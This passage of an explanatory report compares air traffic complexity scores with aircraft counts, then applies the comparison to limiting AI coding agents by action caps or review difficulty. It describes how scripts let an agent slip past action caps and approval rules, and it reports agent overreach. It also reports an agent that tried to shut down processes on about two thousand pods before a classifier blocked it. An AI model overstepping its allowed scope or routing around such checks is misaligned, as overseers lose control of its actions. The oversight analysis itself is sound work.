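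The coordinators responded favorably to a compromise that let them switch between the count, a single complexity score and the bars. However, they had only seen illustrations of the displays and had not used them to manage traffic. Masalonis and colleagues considered the feedback too mixed to choose a design without further experiments.

Errors in a complexity score matter less when the score is a second check than when it is a hard limit, because they don't automatically delay or admit a flight. But a second check can help only after the aircraft count has raised an alert. Prevot and Lee described an example from the Kansas City simulation in which three neighboring sectors each had a threshold of 24 aircraft. The count flagged only Sector 90. The score also put Sectors 94 and 98 over the threshold within 15 to 30 minutes, at values of 28 and 25, because aircraft had to avoid a storm and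 Sector 98 was small with many climbing and descending flights. A coordinator who checked the score only for Sector 90 might have solved its problem by sending flights into Sector 98.

The display at Ames avoided this by showing both the count and the score for every sector, so either could draw the coordinator's attention. That would catch more of the difficult sectors but also produce more alerts. The Cleveland and four-center rating studies had few high ratings, so they are a poor guide to how many of those alerts would be useful.

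### Choosing which flight to move

A coordinator could also use a score to see how much difficulty each flight adds. Lai and Zelinski calculated this by removing one flight, recalculating the sector's score, and taking the difference. The flight whose removal lowers the score most is the first candidate for a delay or a new route.

Suppose two flights cross a sector in the same 15 minutes. One stays level and far from other traffic, while the other changes altitude once and comes close to two other aircraft. Both add the same amount for being in the sector, for density and for crossing its boundaries. If each close pair counts once, and ignoring the small variance terms, removing the second flight lowers the score by another 0.2 + 2 × 1.2 = 2.6 points. An aircraft's presence adds only 2.2 points, so moving the second flight would help about twice as much as an aircraft count would indicate.

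This comparison needs no safe threshold, and anything that stays the same when a flight leaves, such as a sector's baseline, cancels out. But it depends entirely on the weights for individual features, which are often the least reliable part of an index. If the Cleveland model's climbing term is a number of aircraft, removing a climbing aircraft would raise the predicted workload, so software that used the model's weights would advise the coordinator to move level aircraft and leave climbing ones in the sector.

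Lai and Zelinski did not test whether choosing flights to delay based on their effect on the complexity score would help. Their simulator could not select flights that way, so it sometimes delayed flights that added little difficulty.

Kistan, in *A Practical, Route-Based Approach to Airspace Capacity Management*, described a display that leaves more of the choice to the user. A chart shows the load in a sector, and a pop-up lists the flights counted in each bar. When the user tries a delay or a new route, the chart updates and the software checks whether the change would bring aircraft too close together. Kistan thought that measures of sector load gave "a gross picture at best" and that managers needed tools to refine it. Testing a change this way can reveal a problem that a ranking of flights within one sector would miss, such as a new conflict in a neighboring sector.

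Several coordinators in the MITRE interviews told Masalonis and colleagues that they would not reroute flights just to avoid a merge near a sector boundary or a crossing at a narrow angle, but some would check that a reroute made for another reason did not create either. Another coordinator suggested keeping propeller aircraft in a lower sector so that they would not mix with faster jets above. Most of the coordinators would consider these features when choosing a new route, even though they had rated them as fairly unimportant overall.

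The usefulness of such a ranking also depends on how early the coordinator needs it. Prevot and Lee included predicted conflicts in their score no more than 30 minutes ahead, because forecasts beyond that were too unreliable. A controller or supervisor can therefore use the score to identify a flight in a predicted conflict and change its route, but a coordinator cannot use it that way to decide two hours ahead whether to hold the flight at the gate. The coordinator would instead have to rely on features that are easier to forecast, such as a planned climb or a route through a busy crossing.

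## Why aircraft counts remained the operational limit

US traffic managers still decide whether a sector may be overloaded by comparing a predicted number of aircraft with the Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP). In 2019 the FAA changed how it calculates the MAP, partly to account for complexity, but it did not replace the count with a complexity score. The FAA appears not to have explained publicly why dynamic density never became the limit, so the likely reasons have to be inferred from researchers' criticisms of the index, the method the FAA chose instead, and what NASA studied next.

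### The rule in force

The current edition of the FAA's order on running air traffic facilities is dated February 20, 2025. A change that took effect on July 9, 2026 replaced pages on subjects such as space launches and contract towers but did not alter the section on the MAP.

The FAA's *JO 7210.3AA CHG 3* (2019) added the workload-based method for setting MAP values to an earlier edition of the order on February 28, 2019. In its notice of the previous November, the FAA had faulted the 1995 flight-time formula for ignoring each sector's workload and complexity, and how these change over time. It also faulted the formula for covering only single sectors, although facilities often combine sectors. The notice did not mention dynamic density, which researchers had built to reflect complexity as it changes. The FAA called the new method an initial phase of improving its alerts but did not describe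 a later one.

Complexity now affects the limit mainly through the baseline. For example, the model might set a baseline of 13 aircraft for a sector where flows cross and 17 for a similar sector where they run parallel. If the crossing flow stops for the afternoon, the first sector's limit stays at 13 until someone changes it.

Staff may change the MAP value during the day, and the FAA requires them to report such changes to its national command center. In 2016, traffic managers told Hanson and colleagues that this did not work well. They said the software typically did not adjust MAP values automatically, even for storms, and did not show when staff were knowingly working to a lower threshold. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that traffic managers consider complexity more than the published values indicate.

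The FAA's review procedures also rely on MAP alerts. For every red alert, a facility must produce a report on the sector's activity and keep the alert's log entry for 45 days. Staff later review whether the response, or the decision not to respond, worked. If the same sector goes on alert at the same time every day and needs repeated restrictions, they must look for a lasting solution, such as redrawing the sector or spreading out the traffic. A complexity score would have to support these reviews as well as the alerts, which would make switching harder.

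### A workload model that produces a count

The order does not describe the model behind today's baselines. It is probably a version of the model MITRE developed to estimate the capacity of en route sectors, described in *Workload-Based Capacity for Air Traffic Management*. MITRE's model estimates how much time controllers need to handle the traffic in a sector. The sector is at capacity when that workload reaches a set threshold. MITRE used field and laboratory evaluations to set the model's values and to check how many of the controllers' tasks it covered.

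Like the Lincoln Laboratory model, MITRE's converts controllers' time into a number of aircraft, so the traffic manager sees only the resulting count.

MITRE's model also had a possible use in staffing. According to the National Academies, a committee of their Transportation Research Board had urged the FAA to measure the time controllers spend on specific tasks, so that it could estimate how many controllers a given level of traffic needs. MITRE was building a suitable model in the early 2000s, though for sector capacity rather than staffing. The FAA then asked for an expert review of that model to inform its workforce planning, and the review became the board's *Special Report 301* in 2010.

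The National Academies reviewers found serious weaknesses, including a lack of data on how controllers perform their tasks, which had hindered validation throughout the modeling. The modelers could not properly check the assumption that controllers do one task at a time and at a fixed pace, and they knew too little about the radar associate's work.

A workload model's assumptions could change a sector's limit. Suppose a controller spends 35 seconds of a minute on the radio and 20 seconds typing. A model that assumes one task at a time counts 55 seconds of work. If the controller types while pilots read back their instructions, the same tasks might take 40 seconds, and the sector could hold more aircraft than the model allows. The sector could also hold more if the controller works faster in heavy traffic, but it could hold fewer if the controller spends time on planning that the model leaves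 out.

MITRE may have corrected these weaknesses by 2018. The FAA did not explain in its notice how it had tested the version it adopted.

Weak validation is unlikely to be the only reason the FAA passed over dynamic density, since the workload model it adopted came from a line of research with validation problems of its own. An important difference is that the MITRE method produces a number of aircraft for each sector, so the existing software could use it without changing what traffic managers see. Local staff can also compare that number with their experience. Staff who have safely worked 15 aircraft in a sector for years will question a new limit of 11, but they would have little basis for questioning a weight of 1.85 on predicted conflicts. This difference may have influenced the FAA, but that is an inference.

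### Possible reasons for not adopting dynamic density

Researchers and FAA analysts documented most of the problems in this table, but none of them is an official explanation of the FAA's choice.

| Possible reason | Who described the problem | How well it explains the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weights hold only for the sectors used to fit them | Prevot and Lee; Toy | Partly |
| Too many variables | Prevot and Lee | Poorly |
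| Unstable forecasts | Prevot and Lee; Lee and Prevot | Well |
| No obvious remedy for a high score | Masalonis and colleagues; Prevot and Lee | Well |
| No reliable maximum | Welch and colleagues | Well |
| Unmeasured benefit | Hanson and colleagues | Partly |
| Research moved to other goals | Inferred from later projects | Unclear |

Prevot and Lee wrote that the weights change significantly from one sector to another and that regression offers no easy way to adapt them. Fitting weights to each sector nationwide would have taken a lot of work, since the four-center study needed 72 controllers and supervisors to rate traffic from 36 of the country's hundreds of sectors. But when Masalonis and colleagues fitted their model separately to each center, its predictions improved only a little. The FAA could therefore have started with one national set of weights if it had wanted a rough guide.

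The number of variables is a weaker explanation. Prevot and Lee noted that researchers began with more than fifty variables and still had more than ten after narrowing them down, but by 2009 simplified dynamic density had only seven terms, all from data the FAA already collected. Prevot and Lee also complained that traffic managers could not easily interpret the metrics. This explanation is more convincing, because even a short formula can produce a score that nobody knows how to act on.

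Forecasting was a more serious obstacle. Researchers had calculated many of the metrics after the fact and matched them to recorded traffic, so a good fit did not show that the metrics would work with uncertain predictions. Prevot and Lee cited a 2009 study by Bloem and colleagues as evidence that some metrics became very uncertain when predicted one to two hours ahead, which made the combined score fluctuate. Traffic managers often have to act that far ahead. The average errors in the four-center study were steady, but this does not show that the index could identify overloaded periods in time.

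Even with a reliable warning, a traffic manager still has to know which flights to move. Masalonis and colleagues raised this problem in 2003, and Prevot and Lee raised it again in 2011. Software can reduce the problem by recalculating the complexity score with each flight removed in turn, but the FAA would have had to trust the score's weights enough to choose which flights to delay based on them.

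The FAA would also have needed a maximum score. In 2008, Welch and colleagues wrote that despite considerable work on complexity, nobody had an analytical way to accurately estimate the most traffic a sector could hold. The NASA and FAA simulation that looked for a maximum complexity did not establish one, because controllers lost separation at lower scores than those at which they chose to stop.

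The old MAP formula had no better foundation, since its 36 seconds per aircraft was a rule of thumb. But facilities had used it for years and corrected values that did not suit their sectors. They would have had no such experience with a new score, and the FAA would have been responsible for any limit that proved too high. This is probably the strongest explanation, although it too is an inference.

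### A benefit the FAA could not measure

In 2016 Hanson and colleagues recommended that the FAA compare costs and benefits before investing in any new way to calculate baselines. They thought local staff had already made most of the necessary corrections. If so, a better formula would bring less benefit than a comparison with the old formula suggests.

To estimate the savings, the FAA would have to find a delay or detour, identify the traffic manager's decision that caused it, and find out why the manager made it. Hanson and colleagues explained that the agency's records did not allow this. Its delay database assigned delays to a center without naming the sector, and left out many delays in flight. Notices of new routes did not give the cause, and the FAA did not keep the traffic forecasts managers had seen.

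Suppose the software predicts 17 aircraft in a sector with a MAP of 15, and a traffic manager sends three flights on a 40-mile detour. Radar records would show the detours and a peak of 14 aircraft in the sector. An analyst who reviewed them later would find no overload and nothing linking the detours to the MAP. If the sector could easily have handled 17 aircraft that day, nobody would know that the limit had wasted fuel.

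Many restrictions also come from limits on something other than a sector. Hanson and colleagues described flow constrained areas, lines or shapes on the map where traffic managers limit how many flights pass in a given time. Such an area can stand in for several airports and sectors that the same flow affects. A better complexity score for one of those sectors might not change the limit on the whole flow.

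The lack of a measured benefit may have made the FAA cautious, but it did not stop the agency from changing the baseline method two years later. It therefore does not explain why the FAA did not adopt a complexity score, unless a score would have cost much more than a new way of calculating the count. It probably would have, because a score would have required new displays, training and procedures.

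### Aircraft with and without a data link

After 2009, NASA's research increasingly dealt with future traffic, which may have left the FAA with fewer people working on an index for its existing sectors. But NASA's researchers may have turned to future systems because the FAA was not adopting their earlier work, and the order of events does not show which was the cause.

Prevot and Lee designed their complexity score for a system in which controllers would send new routes directly to aircraft by data link. Their normal conditions assumed a MAP of 18 aircraft when none had a data link, 23 when 40 percent did, and 45 when all did. They could adjust the score for present-day traffic, but they tested it in simulations of future equipment.

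In the Kansas City study, published in 2012, Lee and Prevot assumed that an aircraft without a data link takes about a third more work than one with it. They based this figure on earlier simulations, in which the maximum was 24 equipped aircraft, compared with the existing average maximum of 18. Subject experts found the figure reasonable. Two FAA supervisors and six retired Oakland controllers controlled the traffic.

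Lee and Prevot concluded that the score followed controllers' workload ratings better than the aircraft count did. However, the reported significance levels imply that the score's 0.97 correlation with workload was calculated from only six averages.

They also tested whether the score and workload changed by different amounts as more aircraft had a data link. The score fell by 2 aircraft and workload fell by 1.4 points, a difference that was not significant. But this result depends on the units. If controllers had rated workload from 10 to 60 instead of 1 to 6, the same answers would have produced a fall of 14 points, and the same test could have shown a large difference from the score.

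### A measure for automated separation

If software kept aircraft apart, a controller's workload would matter less, and traffic managers would need to know when the software was running out of solutions. *A Complexity Metric for Automated Separation* (Aweiss, 2010) proposed counting the maneuvers each aircraft could make without causing a conflict in the next five minutes.

The software tests whether an aircraft can fly straight, turn 15 or 30 degrees to either side, and climb or descend by up to 5,000 feet in steps of 1,000. It groups these maneuvers into five options: straight, left, right, climb and descend. An option is available only if every maneuver in it is free of conflicts, so an aircraft that could safely turn 15 degrees to the right but not 30 has no right-turn option. An aircraft with none of the five options counts as boxed in.

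Aweiss applied the measure to six hours of recorded traffic from the Fort Worth center, checking every aircraft once a minute. The aircraft had all five options in about 90 percent of the checks and was boxed in during 113 of them, or 0.12 percent.

| Traffic on May 9, 2008 | Average number of aircraft | Boxed-in cases |
|---|---|---|
| Whole center, busiest 15 minutes | 243 | 6 |
| Whole center, a later 15 minutes | 216 | 16 |
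| Sector 37, busiest 15 minutes | 8 | 0 |
| Sector 37, a later 15 minutes | 5 | 8 |

Sector 37, which handles low-altitude arrivals from the northeast, had more boxed-in cases than any other sector over the six hours. Most involved aircraft descending to join the arrivals. The measure therefore identified a kind of traffic that controllers also find difficult.

Across the whole center, the correlation between the aircraft count and either version of the measure was at most 0.24. Aweiss took this as further evidence that the count is a poor measure of complexity, but a low correlation shows only that the two measures differ, not which one better predicts danger. The cases were also not independent, because an aircraft boxed in for four minutes was counted four times. The eight cases in Sector 37 might therefore involve only two or three aircraft.

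An aircraft classed as boxed in may still have an escape, because the strict rule can exclude safe turns and climbs. Aweiss said the measure still needed testing against losses of separation in automated airspace, and suggested it could then become a real-time warning for traffic managers.

### Dynamic density for air taxis

By 2022 NASA researchers were using "dynamic density" for a measure that had little to do with controllers. In *Urban Air Mobility Airspace Dynamic Density*, Spirkovska, Kulkarni and colleagues adapted it to proposed corridors for electric aircraft carrying people and cargo across cities, where they expected automated systems to control most of the traffic. Their score predicts where aircraft will have to change course often to stay apart, which could drain their batteries.

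Five terms were chosen by comparing the factors in earlier indices with the causes of accidents on a two-lane highway. Distances are in nautical miles, and *e* is about 2.718.

| What the term measures | Contribution before weighting |
|---|---|
| Aircraft per unit of area, *d* | 1.4^*d* − 1 |
| Clusters per unit of area, *c* | 1.5^*c* − 1 |
| Average number of aircraft in a cluster, *s* | 1.2^*s* − 1 |
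| Average distance between nearest pairs, *m* | 50 × *e*^(−5*m*) |
| Distance between the closest two aircraft, *p* | 30 × *e*^(−20*p*) |

Each aircraft in a cluster is within 3,750 feet of another. The first three terms grow at an increasing rate as the corridor fills. Doubling the density from 2 aircraft to 4 nearly triples the first term, from 0.96 to 2.84. The last term is 0.2 when the closest pair is a quarter of a mile apart and 4.1 when it is a tenth of a mile apart. The two distance terms rise smoothly as aircraft get closer, which avoids the sudden drop at 25 miles in the Denver formula.

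The constants, however, have less evidence behind them than the Denver weights. Spirkovska and colleagues chose values that seemed reasonable, leaving validation to later work and the relative weights of the five terms to be learned from future data. They suggested that when the score was high, authorities could open another corridor or operators could choose a different route, but they did not set a maximum score.

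*Vertiport Dynamic Density* (Spirkovska, 2023) applied dynamic density to vertiports, the small airports that air taxis would use. Its example vertiport has one landing pad and five parking spots. Each landing or takeoff occupies the pad for a minute, and an aircraft cannot land unless a parking spot is free.

A count of arrivals may not reflect the resulting delays. Suppose three air taxis are due one minute apart at a site with five parking spots. If at least three spots are empty, all three aircraft can land on time. If all five are full, an aircraft has to take off before each landing, so the three arrivals land one, two and three minutes late, even if the departing aircraft are ready to leave.

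Spirkovska's software tells pilots close to the vertiport how long a delay to expect and gives those farther away a general category of congestion. A pilot, or the automated system flying the aircraft, can compare the delay with the remaining battery charge and decide whether to continue, change speed or divert. A delay in minutes is much easier to act on than a weighted score. Spirkovska reported that the software gave better insight into congestion and delays than an aircraft count did, but the test used an invented schedule at a single vertiport.

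The measure is advisory, and Spirkovska presented it as a way to avoid stricter limits on arrivals. Traffic managers could leave landing slots empty in case flights are late, but those slots are wasted when flights are on time. With a good forecast of delay, the vertiport could schedule flights up to its full capacity and let pilots divert when necessary. This approach depends on having somewhere nearby to land, so it would not transfer easily to a crowded en route sector.

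### European research and sector decisions

Researchers in Europe have also studied complexity, often to help supervisors decide when to split or combine sectors, which requires less advance notice than holding flights on the ground.

In 2005 Hilburn and Flynn described work on complexity and capacity for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organization. According to Prevot and Lee's summary, controllers named twelve factors that make traffic difficult, including bunched traffic, busy radio frequencies, restricted military areas and crossing points close to a sector boundary. Some were "precursor" factors, which make others harder to deal with.

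A simple weighted sum does not represent precursors well. If each crossing adds 2 points and a busy radio frequency adds 1, ten crossings score 20 with a quiet radio and 21 with a busy one. But if the busy radio makes every crossing 50% harder, the score should be 30. Prevot and Lee's score similarly uses weather to multiply the aircraft count.

The 2026 London forecast by Henderson and colleagues is one tool for supervisors. Its one-day trial took place in the same sector that supplied its past traffic data, so the results do not show how well it would work elsewhere. Another sector would need its own record of which routes interact. Neither that trial nor the simulation study of Austrian airspace by Samardžić and colleagues is evidence that a European air traffic provider uses a complexity score as a binding limit on traffic.

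## Limiting AI agents by number of actions or by difficulty of review

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as reading files, editing code and running commands. Supervisors of agents have a choice much like the traffic manager's. They can set an action cap, which limits how many actions an agent may take in a period or before a human check, or they can try to limit review difficulty, the time and skill a person needs to judge correctly whether the agent's work is acceptable. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where companies already use agents heavily and record who reviewed each change.

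### What current products limit

Anthropic's *agent loop*, a documentation page for developers who build agents on its Claude models, describes caps on turns and spending. In each turn, the model responds and the software carries out any tool calls in the response, such as requests to read a file or run a command. In the page's example, an agent fixing failing tests runs the tests in the first turn, reads two files in the second, edits one and reruns the tests in the third, and reports success in the fourth, making five tool calls in total. A cap of two turns would have stopped the agent before it edited anything.

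The spending cap also covers subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. Once the total reaches the cap, the software starts no more subagents and stops those running in the background. Spending can slightly exceed the cap because the cost of a response is known only after it arrives. At either cap, the run ends with an error message, and the developer can resume it later. Strands Agents, another toolkit, similarly limits turns and tokens (the units of text a model processes) and lets an outside program cancel a run. For agents working in parallel, Anthropic's *CLI reference* lists commands that show all active sessions, print their recent output and stop them.

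AI agents usually ask for approval based on the kind of action rather than the number of actions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. Under one common permission policy that OpenAI describes, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this works at OpenAI with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. A second AI agent reviewed the 720 and denied 7. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

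Anthropic made a similar arrangement the default for many users of its coding agent in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated classifier that checks each action and blocks those it rates as too risky. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's system also stops a run after repeated denials. Both products therefore still use a count as a trigger, but they count refusals instead of actions.

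The automated reviewers assess risk, which differs from review difficulty. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what its reviewer denies, including sending secrets to untrusted destinations and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. A command that deletes a company's customer database is extremely risky but easy to judge. A 400-line change to how the company calculates its bills may be easy to undo, yet take an experienced programmer an afternoon to check.

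### Twice as many changes, with less review of each

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can examine before someone merges it into the shared code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company was labeling about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

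Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

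The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. One plausible explanation is that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved the rest more quickly. But an approval without comment is not necessarily careless, since a simple, correct change needs no comment.

Data from many more organizations show a less uniform decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no trace of AI use, and this rate stayed steady. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. Among people who operate fleets of agents, the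 rate fell below 30 percent, or to about 40 percent in repositories (projects' collections of code) that were active throughout. Their rate was already only around 50 percent in early 2024, so agents do not explain all of the difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review.

### What a flat revert rate can miss

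If hurried reviewers let more bad code through, developers might have to undo more of it. He and colleagues measured the share of pull requests that were reverts, which cancel an earlier change, and found that it fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change. The share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91 to 85 percent, but this is weak evidence about quality because more lenient reviewers let more through.

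The researchers took the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The results do not show that defects stayed rare, because developers revert defective changes only when they notice the defects.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with a defect | 50 | 160 |
| Defects that someone notices | 20 | 40 |
| Changes reverted | 10 | 20 |
| Revert rate | 1% | 1% |
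| Defects nobody has noticed | 30 | 120 |

The revert rate is 1 percent in both periods, although the share of changes with a defect has risen from 5 to 8 percent and the number of unnoticed defects has quadrupled. Less careful review could produce this pattern by itself, because a reviewer who would have caught a defect before the merge might also have recognized it afterward.

Developers can also fix a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one, especially when an agent can write the fix in minutes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell from the data whether the extra fixes were for old defects or for new ones in AI-written code. The data also did not cover service failures or code that works but will be hard to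 maintain.

### Predicting how much review a change will get

The closest equivalent to a complexity index for agents is a model that predicts review effort when a pull request opens. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) built one from 33,707 pull requests that agents submitted to 2,807 public repositories. They measured effort as the total number of reviews and comments on each pull request, and tried to identify the fifth that required the most effort, using features such as lines changed, file types and description length.

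They scored it by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-effort pull request above a randomly chosen one that isn't high-effort. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test data | Size of the change alone | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Later pull requests | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Repositories not used to fit the model | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Size alone did almost as well as the full model on later pull requests, but it did much worse in unfamiliar repositories, where a 200-line change could be routine or unusual. The aircraft count has a similar weakness, since it works best as a proxy for difficulty in a sector that staff know.

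If maintainers looked at only the fifth of pull requests that the full model ranked highest, they would find 69 percent of the high-effort ones. The model was least useful for small changes. Among pull requests of under 51 lines, 3.5 percent of those it ranked in the top fifth needed high effort, compared with 50 percent among those of 124 to 324 lines.

Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, tried to predict the amount of review effort instead of picking out the top fifth, with much less success. Using information available at submission, their models reached an R² of 0.20 for the number of review comments and 0.12 for the time until merging. They pointed out that a small change can raise a difficult design question, while a large one may follow a familiar pattern. Time to merge also depends on whether a reviewer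 is free and how long the automated tests take.

Both studies measured how much attention reviewers gave a change, which may be less than it needed. In Dao and colleagues' data, 28.3 percent of pull requests merged almost immediately. If one of them contained a subtle security flaw that nobody looked for, it would still count as low-effort, and a model fitted to such data would predict low effort for similar changes.

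Different measures of effort also give conflicting results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it examined merged faster on average than people's, which suggests easier work, but those from four of the five drew more comments, which suggests harder work. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review.

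### How people answer repeated approval requests

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. Users do reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, but they may do so because they prefer another design, not because they have found a danger.

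Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command, while the automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

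Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was promoting the classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The decline during a session may also partly reflect differences between people, because testers who approve everything quickly get through more requests.

Participants in another experiment were much more cautious. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that people who answered requests as the agent worked approved 40 percent of the overreaching actions they saw. The gap between the two experiments suggests that the approval rate depends heavily on the task, the wording of the request and how many requests came before.

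An agent's approval request may not contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 problem reports it analyzed. Of those, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved uninformative requests. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run.

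### Forty lookups and six permission changes

Suppose an agent looks up 40 files in one session. In another, it makes six irreversible changes to permissions, all in the same shared configuration file. A cap of 20 actions would stop the first session halfway and let the second finish.

A weighted index could reverse this. The weights below are invented, and no study has tested them:

score = actions + 3 × permission changes + 2 × changes to shared configuration + 5 × irreversible changes

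Each lookup scores 1. Each of the six changes scores 1 + 3 + 2 + 5 = 11.

| Session | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forty lookups | 40 | 40 |
| Six changes | 6 | 66 |

The ranking depends on the weights. If every action scored 2 points instead of 1, the lookups would total 80 and the changes 72, and the index would give the same ranking as the count. The weight of 5 for irreversible changes also reflects the harm a mistake could do more than the difficulty of spotting one. It belongs in a measure of review difficulty only because a reviewer should check more thoroughly when a change can't be undone.

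The formula also treats the six changes as separate, although they affect the same file. One change might let a group of employees read the payroll folder, and another might add an outside contractor to that group. Each could be reasonable alone, but together they give the contractor access to the payroll. Six changes make 15 pairs to check for interactions like this. The formula gives any two changes 22 points whether or not they interact, just as the Denver formula could not represent how one aircraft limits another's options.

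Now suppose that the agent writes a script containing 44 lookups and the same six changes, then runs it with one command.

| How the software measures the script | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| By the command that starts it | 1 | 1 |
| By the operations inside it | 50 | 110 |

Fifty operations now count as one action under an action cap. The index has the same problem unless the software examines the script, and even that may not be enough if the script downloads more code or chooses its targets while running. A spending cap would not help much either, because it limits the cost of having the model write a short script, not the number of operations the script performs.

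Scripts already weaken approval rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let the agent run any command beginning with "python". Anthropic reported that 43 percent of active command-line users had similar rules, which its automatic mode now ignores. Anthropic also described an agent in its own offices that tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods, small groups of programs running on a computer cluster. The classifier blocked the attempt. The number of commands would have been far lower than the number of pods targeted.

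### Review time or planted errors

To fit real weights, a developer would need a measure of difficulty. Review time is the easiest to collect, because software can record when a reviewer opens a change and when they approve it. However, a tired reviewer approves difficult work quickly, so an index fitted to review time might give low scores to the work that people check least.

Past approvals have the same problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than because their trust has grown.

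A better measure of review difficulty would be the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Researchers would insert known defects into agents' work, ask people to review it, and then remove any defects that got through. If reviewers caught 80 percent of the errors in one kind of change and 30 percent in another, the second would be harder to review correctly, however long either took. Anthropic's study used this method for a single obvious danger, but none of the studies described here has used it to fit a review-difficulty index. The main drawbacks are cost and limited realism. Reviewers who know about the test will look harder, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than agents' real errors.

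Planted errors would also avoid relying on reviewers to agree about what is risky, because the researcher already knows which changes are defective. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model judge 125 agent actions as each of three reviewers. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. The reviewers were simulated, so this is only weak evidence of how far real reviewers would differ.

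### Whether difficulty is known before the agent acts

Dao's and Pansuriya's models make their predictions when a pull request opens, after the agent has finished the work. That is early enough to choose a reviewer or return the change, but too late to prevent the agent from producing something nobody can check. Before the agent starts, the software has only the user's request, and a request like "Clean up the login code" could lead to 10 changed lines or 2,000.

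A plan would give an earlier estimate. If the agent listed the files it expected to change and any permissions it needed, software could score the plan and later compare it with what the agent did. This is an inference from how the products work, and it assumes the plan is accurate. Users readily reject plans, which suggests they pay attention at this stage.

Individual actions are easier to judge in advance, because the software has the exact command before running it. It can also check the context, as Anthropic's classifier does when it checks whether code is going to a public or private destination and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Without needing a two-hour forecast, an index could use the same information to update its score after each action and pause the agent when the total became too high.

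Users might instead write their own rules in advance, but in the early results of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who did so blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who answered requests during the work. Only 16 participants had written rules, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from about 10 to 40 points.

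### Whether weights transfer between reviewers and tasks

An index fitted in one company may not suit another. Dao and colleagues' full model was less accurate in unfamiliar repositories, though still well above chance. It transferred better between agents, with an AUC above 0.95 when they tested it on work by an agent left out of the fitting data.

Weights fitted to people's work may not apply to agents' work. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, studied 40,214 pull requests by people and agents and compared the factors that predicted merging. Features of the review process had contrasting effects in the two groups. Merging is a different outcome from review difficulty, but the result is a reason to fit separate weights for people and agents.

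The difficulty of a review also depends on the reviewer's skill. A security engineer might check the six permission changes in ten minutes, while a web designer might spend an hour on them and still miss the contractor's access to the payroll. An index computed only from the work would be the same for both reviewers. It may be practical to use rough weights for everyone and set a different threshold for each team, or to assign work by expertise. These studies tested neither approach.

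### What an alert would tell someone to do

When an agent reaches a cap of 20 actions, the supervisor gets a clear alert and can end the run or allow 20 more. But the alert doesn't include anything to help the supervisor choose, so a busy supervisor may keep allowing more.

A score of 66 is no more helpful unless the display also lists what produced it. With that list, the supervisor of the six changes could ask the agent to save a copy of the old configuration, which would make the changes reversible and lower the score to 36, or could send only the permission changes to a security engineer. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly proposes that approval requests show the user whether an action can be reversed. There is no evidence yet that these proposals lead to better decisions.

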